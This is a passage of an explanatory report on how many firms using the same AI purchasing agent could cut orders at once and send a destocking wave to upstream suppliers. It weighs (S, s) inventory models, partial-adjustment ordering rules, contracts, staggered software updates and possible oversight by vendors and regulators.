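The calculations so far have assumed that firms recognize a drop in orders as temporary and keep their forecasts unchanged. If they lower their forecasts instead, firms that have never used the agent also destock in response.

Suppose every firm in the four-tier chain moves its sales forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest order it received. Firms without the agent still hold four weeks of expected sales. If such a firm receives an order 10 units smaller than usual, it lowers its forecast by 1 unit and its inventory target by 4. It therefore orders 14 fewer units from its own supplier, which may then do the same.

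If a quarter of firms use the agent and cut in one week, the producer's orders now fall to 30 instead of 60. If a tenth of firms use it, they fall to 72 instead of 84. If half use it, the producer receives no orders. The extra losses come mainly from firms that don't use the agent and have revised their forecasts fairly cautiously.

Reactive destocking also creates a rebound. When every firm uses the agent and revises its forecast in this way, the producer receives orders for 0, 0 and 54 units in the first three weeks, a loss of 246 units instead of 160. Orders rise to 111 in the fourth week and stay above 100 for many weeks, because firms slowly realise that consumers haven't stopped buying and raise their targets again. The producer eventually recovers the extra 86 units, but it may already have laid off workers or closed a production line.

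Lee and colleagues call this mechanism "double forecasting", in which each firm bases its forecast on orders that other firms' forecasts have already distorted. The result is sensitive to the weight of a tenth, which is an assumption. A firm that ignored a single bad week would add nothing to the wave. An AI agent might be better than older software at recognising that a customer is destocking if it could see consumer sales or read the customer's announcements, but it might be worse if it treated every drop in orders as significant.

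### Do different stock levels protect suppliers?

Differences in stock are a good reason to doubt that shared software would synchronize orders, because a firm with a full warehouse and one about to run out can follow the same rule and act differently. These differences matter little under an order-up-to rule, where firms with very different stocks usually cut their orders by the same amount when the target falls. But many firms don't order every week. They wait until stock falls to a lower threshold, s, and then place a large order that restores it to an upper level, S. Economists call this an (S, s) rule.

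Suppose a firm sells 100 units a week and orders 400 whenever its inventory position falls to 100, bringing the position back to 500. Its supplier receives an order from it every fourth week. If the supplier has many such customers and their positions are spread evenly between 100 and 500, a quarter of them order each week. Total weekly orders then average 100 units per firm, which matches sales.

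Andrew Caplin studied this case in a 1985 paper and showed that (S, s) rules make orders vary more than sales, according to the summary in *Aggregation, State Dependence, and Dynamics*. Fisher and Hornstein (1994) explain in *(S, s) Inventory Policies in General Equilibrium* that the effect depends on the number of firms. Caplin found that when each firm's sales vary independently, firms' stocks spread out evenly over time. The total orders of a limited number of firms still vary more than their total sales, but the fluctuations in the average order disappear as the number of firms grows.

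In *Dynamic (S, s) Economies*, Caballero and Engel (1991) prove a stronger result that also covers shocks common to all firms. If firms' positions are evenly spread and unrelated to the other differences between them, total orders behave as if every firm replaced its sales immediately. In the example, if everyone's sales rise by 10% for a week, slightly more firms reach the threshold, and total orders also rise by 10%. Each firm's orders are extremely uneven, but the supplier sees no amplification.

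Firms' stock levels can be unrelated even when their sales are closely linked. *Uniform distribution of inventory positions in two-echelon periodic review systems* (2002) studies a supplier with several retailers that order in batches of a fixed size. Although the retailers' sales depend on one another, in the long run each retailer's inventory position is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and is independent of the others'. Knowing that one retailer is about to order therefore wouldn't help predict whether another is.

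Differences in firms' stock levels thus protect suppliers against ordinary fluctuations in sales, but not against an agent changing the thresholds themselves. Suppose the agent lowers both thresholds by 40 units, so that firms reorder at 60 and fill up to 460. No firm has yet fallen below 100, so nobody orders until the emptiest firms have sold another 40 units, which takes two fifths of a week. Orders in the first week therefore average 60 units per firm instead of 100. This 40-unit drop is the same as under an order-up-to rule, even though the firms started with different amounts of stock.

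Orders would fall less if the agent lowered only the upper threshold. Each firm would then order 360 units instead of 400, but only when it next reached the lower threshold. Weekly orders would average 90 units per firm for three weeks, then jump to 126 in the fourth, because the first firms to place smaller orders would already be reordering. A vendor's choice of which setting to change could therefore determine whether orders dip by 40% or 10%.

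### When a shock puts firms in step

A large shock can also destroy the even spread of stocks across firms. Caballero and Engel point out that a sudden common change pushes many firms over their thresholds at once, so they start their next cycle together.

A rush of buying could have this effect. Suppose the firms in the example are wholesalers whose retail customers all use an agent that stocks up after a storm warning. In one day, the retailers buy an extra 200 units from each wholesaler. Half of the wholesalers fall to or below their threshold and immediately refill to 500. Their supplier then receives the following orders, even if the wholesalers' sales return to normal the next day.

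| Time after the rush | Average order per wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Same day | 250 |
| Week 1 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 100 |
| Week 3 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 200 |

The four-week pattern then repeats, and the supplier receives no orders every fourth week, although nobody has decided to hold less stock. If the wholesalers had ordered a fixed batch of 400 instead of refilling to 500, their positions would have remained evenly spread. The details of an ordering rule can therefore determine whether orders keep swinging after a shock has passed.

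In real markets, week-to-week differences in firms' sales gradually put their orders out of step again. In one of Caballero and Engel's examples, the effect of the bunching almost disappears within nine months if the random variation in a firm's position over a year is half the gap between its thresholds. If the variation is a tenth of the gap, this takes about 18 years. For the wholesalers, independent weekly variations of 20 units would add up to about 144 units over a year, or 36% of the gap. By the same method, their orders would take more than a year to fall out of step. If each firm's good weeks made up for its bad ones, some of the bunching would never disappear.

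Shared software could slow this process by making firms' thresholds more alike. Caballero and Engel show that later common shocks don't separate firms with identical thresholds, because the shocks move all the firms through the cycle at the same speed. Firms with different thresholds do drift apart. If one firm orders every four weeks and another every five, they order in the same week only once in 20 weeks. An agent that gave all its clients the same default four-week cycle would remove that difference. However, Caballero and Engel also found examples in which giving firms with random sales different thresholds made the bunching fade more slowly.

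No one has tested whether LLM agents would synchronize their orders in this way. The agents in Amar's factory game ordered in batches but without fixed thresholds, and random differences in their decisions would help to spread out the timing of firms' orders.

### From one supplier to the whole economy

A wave that stops a raw-material producer for a week could be hard to notice in national statistics. In the four-tier example, consumers never buy less, and the retailer's orders fall by only 40 units. The producer's loss is four times as large because the cuts of all four firms add up in its orders.

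Economists disagree about whether inventories make recessions deeper. Khan and Thomas, in *Inventories and the Business Cycle*, built a model of the US economy in which delivery costs lead firms to use (S, s) rules. The model reproduces two thirds of the variation in inventory investment over the business cycle, and it generates production that varies more than sales. Even so, its results challenge the common belief that inventories amplify economy-wide fluctuations. Fisher and Hornstein, however, found strong amplification of some shocks in a model where the number of retailers and their prices respond to economic conditions.

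The Fisher and Hornstein model keeps each firm's ordering rule fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that lowers thousands of inventory targets in the same week. The orders lost in that case would depend on how much stock the agent's clients hold and how much of it they shed. If a tenth of firms used the agent, held as much stock as other firms, and each cut it by a tenth, total inventories would fall by 1%. That would be a small adjustment if it were spread across the economy, but it could leave an industry's suppliers without work if the cuts all fell on that industry in one week.

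## What would weaken or prevent such a wave?

A destocking wave ends when firms reach their new inventory targets, because they then have to buy as much as they sell. How long this takes depends on the size of the cut. An agent that reorders daily can reduce its stock by three days of sales by skipping three orders, and it may reach its target before the supplier knows why the orders stopped. The target therefore limits the total business a supplier loses, but not how suddenly the loss comes.

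### Minimum stocks, prices and delivery times

Many firms keep a minimum stock so that shelves stay full or production lines keep running. If a retailer holds 400 units and must keep at least 250, its agent can cut no more than 150. This limit is loose, since the 12% cut used to illustrate the Lehman Wave would remove only 48 units. The minimum restricts destocking even less if managers set it in weeks of expected sales, because an agent that lowers the sales forecast by a tenth also lowers the minimum, from 250 units to 225.

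Lower prices should bring buyers back, since even a 5% discount can make buying weeks early worthwhile. The carriers in the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues changed their prices every day, but a supplier that revises its price list every quarter might not offer a discount until long after the agents had finished destocking.

Lee and colleagues report that Procter & Gamble, Kraft and Pillsbury moved away from temporary discounts towards constant low prices. This steadies orders in normal times, because retailers no longer stock up during promotions, but it removes a reason to buy in a slump. Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the buyer commits to a large quantity at a discount and the supplier delivers it in evenly spaced instalments. In a slump, such a deal could give the supplier steady work without filling the buyer's warehouse at once.

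Short lead times would weaken the wave if firms had them before the slump began. If two retailers each sell 100 units a week and an agent cuts their stock targets by 10%, the one that needs two weeks of stock sheds 20 units and the one that needs four weeks sheds 40. Lead times that shorten only during the slump can lead to further cuts, because firms then need less stock than before.

A supplier can also keep the wave from travelling further upstream by continuing to produce and letting its own stock grow. But according to Fransoo and Udenio, production tends to vary more than sales, and firms tend to build up stock in booms and run it down in slumps. They explain that this is hard to reconcile with economists' earlier assumption that firms generally keep production steady because changing output is usually expensive. Producing for stock also takes cash, which many firms lacked in 2008.

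### Contracts that limit revisions

A binding contract can limit a buyer's first cut before it reaches the supplier. Lee and colleagues describe a common type that they observed at companies such as Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Lands' End. The buyer sends its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the forecast by up to 30%, and after another four weeks it may change the second forecast by up to 15%. This third forecast is a binding order.

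Suppose a buyer has forecast 100 units for every week, and its agent now tries to cut purchases as far as the contract allows.

| Delivery due | Lowest quantity the buyer can still choose |
|---|---|
| Within 10 weeks | 100 |
| In 10 to 14 weeks | 85 |
| In 14 to 18 weeks | 59.5 |
| In more than 18 weeks | 0 |

Correlated decisions do much less damage when the contract sets the worst case in advance. The supplier has ten weeks to slow its plant, no matter how many of its customers use the same agent.

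Lee and colleagues recommend these contracts to stop buyers from inflating their orders during shortages, not to prevent destocking. In a real downturn, the contracts protect the supplier by leaving the buyer with excess stock. If the buyer's sales fall to 90 units a week while it has to accept 100, it accumulates an extra 100 units in ten weeks and has more to shed afterwards. The contracts also help only if suppliers enforce them. Customers cancelled many orders in 2008, and a supplier may prefer to release a valued customer rather than sue.

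### Closing only part of the gap

A firm can avoid sudden cuts without a contract by changing its ordering rule. Under a partial-adjustment rule, each order closes only a fraction β of the gap between the inventory position and its target:

order = expected sales + β × (target − inventory position)

With β = 1, this is the order-up-to rule. The position here still includes the goods the firm will sell in the coming week. Suppose a retailer that sells 100 units a week has a position of 400. Its agent misreads a report and lowers the target to 300, then corrects the mistake two weeks later.

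| Week | Target | Order if β = 1 | Order if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 107 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 106 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 105 |

With the slower rule, the agent corrects its mistake before making most of the cut. If the lower target is deliberate and permanent, the supplier still loses 100 units, but over many weeks. The rule also reduces the effect of a lower sales forecast. If the agent lowers expected sales from 100 to 90 and the target from 400 to 360, the next order is 82 units instead of 50.

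The rule has to count goods on order in full. In the earlier example, the firm that swung above and below its target for months also closed only half of the gap each week, but it ignored what it had already ordered.

*Current economic downturn and supply chain* (Cannella, Ashayeri and colleagues, 2013) tested the rule on a simulated retailer, wholesaler and manufacturer. Consumer demand fell from eight units to four in period 5 and returned to eight in period 21. The table compares the order-up-to rule with the slowest adjustment tested.

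| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average backlog, β = 1 | 0.90 | 6.65 | 11.38 |
| Average backlog, β = 0.2 | 2.68 | 5.70 | 3.85 |
| Average stock, β = 1 | 22.3 | 53.0 | 65.1 |
| Average stock, β = 0.2 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 28.4 |

The manufacturer kept less than half as much stock and still had a much smaller backlog. The retailer's backlog tripled, so its customers waited longer. A retailer acting in its own interest might therefore refuse to slow down.

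The British supermarket chain Tesco adopted such a rule after researchers found that its ordering system raised the daily variability of work in its distribution centres by 185%. Cannella and colleagues report that Tesco applied it to long-lasting products with high sales, which made up 65% of its UK sales by value. The workload then varied only about 75% as much as sales, and Tesco saved an estimated £28 million a year. Tesco kept the benefit because the swings had affected its own distribution centres. Where independent suppliers benefit instead, Cannella and colleagues recommend that the suppliers compensate the retailer.

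The compensation may not have to be large. A firm that decides to shed 100 units but closes only a fifth of the gap each week has 80 units too many after the first order, then 64, then 51. In total, this is equivalent to storing 400 extra units for one week. If holding a unit for a week costs 0.5% of its value, the delay costs the firm the value of two units. A firm about to run out of cash would still refuse, but one whose agent had merely read bad news might accept.

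### Stopping orders from falling too far

The budget caps that lowered AI agents' costs and made them more reliable in the beer game limit excessive orders but don't stop agents from cutting orders. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total consumer demand, and an agent that orders nothing never comes near that cap.

A minimum weekly order could prevent a collapse in orders. In the four-tier chain described earlier, simultaneous cuts left the raw-material producer with no orders one week and 40 units the next. If every firm had to order at least 80 units a week, the producer would receive 80 a week for eight weeks. It would still lose orders for 160 units, but it could keep its plant running.

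The minimum leaves firms with excess stock if consumers really do buy less. A retailer whose sales fell to 60 units would add 20 to its stock every week. A limit on how fast orders can change is more flexible, but it can also leave firms with excess stock. If each weekly order had to be at least 90% of the previous one, a firm whose sales suddenly halved would need seven weeks to cut its orders from 100 units to below 50. By then it would have bought about 120 units more than it had sold. Long and colleagues warn that overly strict limits can stop an agent from responding to a genuine shock, and this applies to minimum orders as well as spending caps.

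Managers could let the agent order freely within the limits and require their approval for any order below them. They would then examine a few unusual orders instead of hundreds of routine ones. With a minimum of 80 units, for example, the earlier order of 42, which followed a gloomy report, would have needed a manager's approval.

Managers who approve only individual orders can miss a gradual cut, because an agent that lowers its inventory target a little every week may never cross the limit that triggers a review. They would also need to approve any large cumulative change in the target or forecast. Approval works best when managers have information that the agent lacks, such as what a large customer has told them.

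### Keeping clients out of step

Spreading orders across the week prevents them from bunching. Procter & Gamble did something similar by reserving regular delivery slots with its customers, such as the first and third Tuesdays of each month.

Staggering the dates when agents may change inventory targets would also give people more time to catch a mistake before it spreads. If a vendor divided 1,000 clients evenly over 20 working days, 50 would review their targets each day, and a mistake discovered after three days would have been acted on by 150 clients instead of 1,000. This protection disappears if agents can change their targets between reviews in response to alarming news.

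Software updates are easier to control, since the vendor decides when they happen. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, recommend introducing model updates gradually and add that regulators might have to control the timing of updates to the most important systems. In the earlier example, an update cut each client's order from 100 units to 92. If the vendor first gave that update to 50 of its 1,000 clients, total orders would fall by only 0.4% that week. The vendor would probably also notice the 8-unit drop, because if each client's orders normally vary with a standard deviation of 20 units, the average of 50 clients varies by only about 2.8.

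Data showing steady consumer sales could keep suppliers from mistaking their customers' destocking for lost demand and lowering their own forecasts, but it wouldn't undo the original cuts. Lee and colleagues say that a common set of sales data is "not the total solution", because firms that forecast in different ways will still distort demand. Giving them all the same AI agent would remove that difference, but an error in the data could then mislead every tier at once. Retailers would also need a reason to share their sales figures, a question that Lee and colleagues leave open.

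It is less clear whether agents should see what other buyers are doing. Showing carriers' remaining capacity was the one clear success in the freight simulation, raising the combined gains of shippers and carriers by about a fifth. But a shipper has good reason to avoid a full carrier, whereas a buyer who learns that others are cutting orders may expect prices to fall and delay its own orders too. Sharing purchasing plans among competitors could also create legal problems. Ballestero and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official saying that companies should ask "whether the tool facilitates coordination with competitors".

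Firms' decisions might be less alike if they used different AI models, but the evidence conflicts. Different models agreed much less often than copies of the same model when naming cities or colours, while mixing three vendors' models had no clear effect on the choice of freight carrier. Inventory decisions are probably more like choosing a carrier. A firm could at least test how similarly models answer before relying on them to differ. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of models that gave similar answers without any incentive also tended to match when rewarded for differing.

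Giving agents different information may do more. When each GPT agent in the freight simulation chose from ten random carriers instead of all 20, the top three carriers' final share was roughly 30% instead of 43%. Much of that drop was mechanical, since agents can't all choose the same carrier if some don't see it. Purchasing agents could similarly put more weight on their own clients' sales and less on public news, though nobody has tested whether this would stop them from cutting orders at the same time.

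### Would capable agents steady orders anyway?

The best argument against worrying about a wave is that good software would avoid many of the mistakes that make order swings worse. Long and colleagues' best set-up had far lower costs than the student teams, and none of the models in the typhoon experiment amplified demand in normal weather. If agents that count goods already on order replaced planners who neglect them, firms might destock without cutting too far and then having to restock in a hurry.

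For a supplier with many customers, however, the size of each customer's mistakes matters less than whether the mistakes happen together. The table applies the earlier formula for shared errors to 1,000 firms that each order about 100 units a week, using assumed errors and correlations.

| | Typical error of one firm | Correlation between firms' errors | Typical error in the average order |
|---|---|---|---|
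| Human planners, independent | 30 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Human planners, slightly correlated | 30 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Shared AI agent | 10 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

With the AI agent, each firm's errors are a third as large as they were with human planners. Suppliers benefit if total orders also become steadier, which happens with these numbers if the correlation between the planners' errors was above about 0.03.

When people plan orders, firms' swings largely offset one another in ordinary times, as Bray and Mendelson's figures suggest, but human decisions can become highly correlated in a crisis, as they did in 2008. AI agents could therefore do better than people in a credit squeeze and worse after a faulty update or a misleading report that human planners would have responded to in different ways.

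Training can improve an agent in both respects if it includes the right situations. Long and colleagues trained their model on random consumer demand, which taught it to order more steadily. The training didn't include a false recession warning or a sudden cash shortage, and an agent can perform well on average without learning to handle either.

### Who could see the risk?

A supplier sees its own customers' orders but usually doesn't know which software they use. The agent's vendor would see much more. In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, about 50 lowered their targets in a normal week, and 600 did in a week with bad news. If clients normally decide independently, a weekly count above 70 would be rare. A vendor could check this count every day and hold back further cuts until someone had investigated. It might not do so, since it would bear little of the suppliers' losses. It also couldn't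 see what rival vendors' agents were doing.

Financial authorities have more experience with automated systems that act together. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but didn't cause it. A brief halt in trading interrupted the fall. US exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% before the last half hour of the day. European Union rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders immediately.

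These rules respond to falling prices and faulty algorithms. They don't require investors to use different AI models, and they don't measure how many rely on the same one. But financial officials, including Gensler, have at least warned of the problem. Large US investment managers also have to disclose their holdings every quarter, and Meng and Chen used quarterly holdings to look for a shared AI signal.

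There seems to be no equivalent for purchasing. US statistics on business inventories appear about six weeks after the month ends and don't distinguish firms by the software they use. Governments that monitor supply chains mostly look for shortages. Drug makers, for example, must warn the US Food and Drug Administration about interruptions that could disrupt supply, but a supplier whose customers had all stopped ordering would have no similar duty.

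Regulators couldn't simply copy the trading halt, because a ban on placing orders would cause the loss of orders they were trying to prevent. Hammond and colleagues mention another option, making systems return to their previous strategies when their behaviour crosses a threshold. For purchasing agents, this could mean restoring last week's inventory targets while orders continued. Hammond and colleagues also recommend monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and testing them together, since developers usually test AI systems in isolation. They expect international oversight to be difficult, because the systems' developers and users are spread across many jurisdictions.

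Liability law might encourage vendors to take precautions, but Hammond and colleagues point out that neither the developer nor the user of an agent may be liable for harm that they didn't intend and couldn't reasonably have expected. A supplier ruined because many customers each cut their orders slightly would also struggle to show who was responsible. As researchers publish more evidence that copies of an agent can make the same mistake, vendors should find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it.
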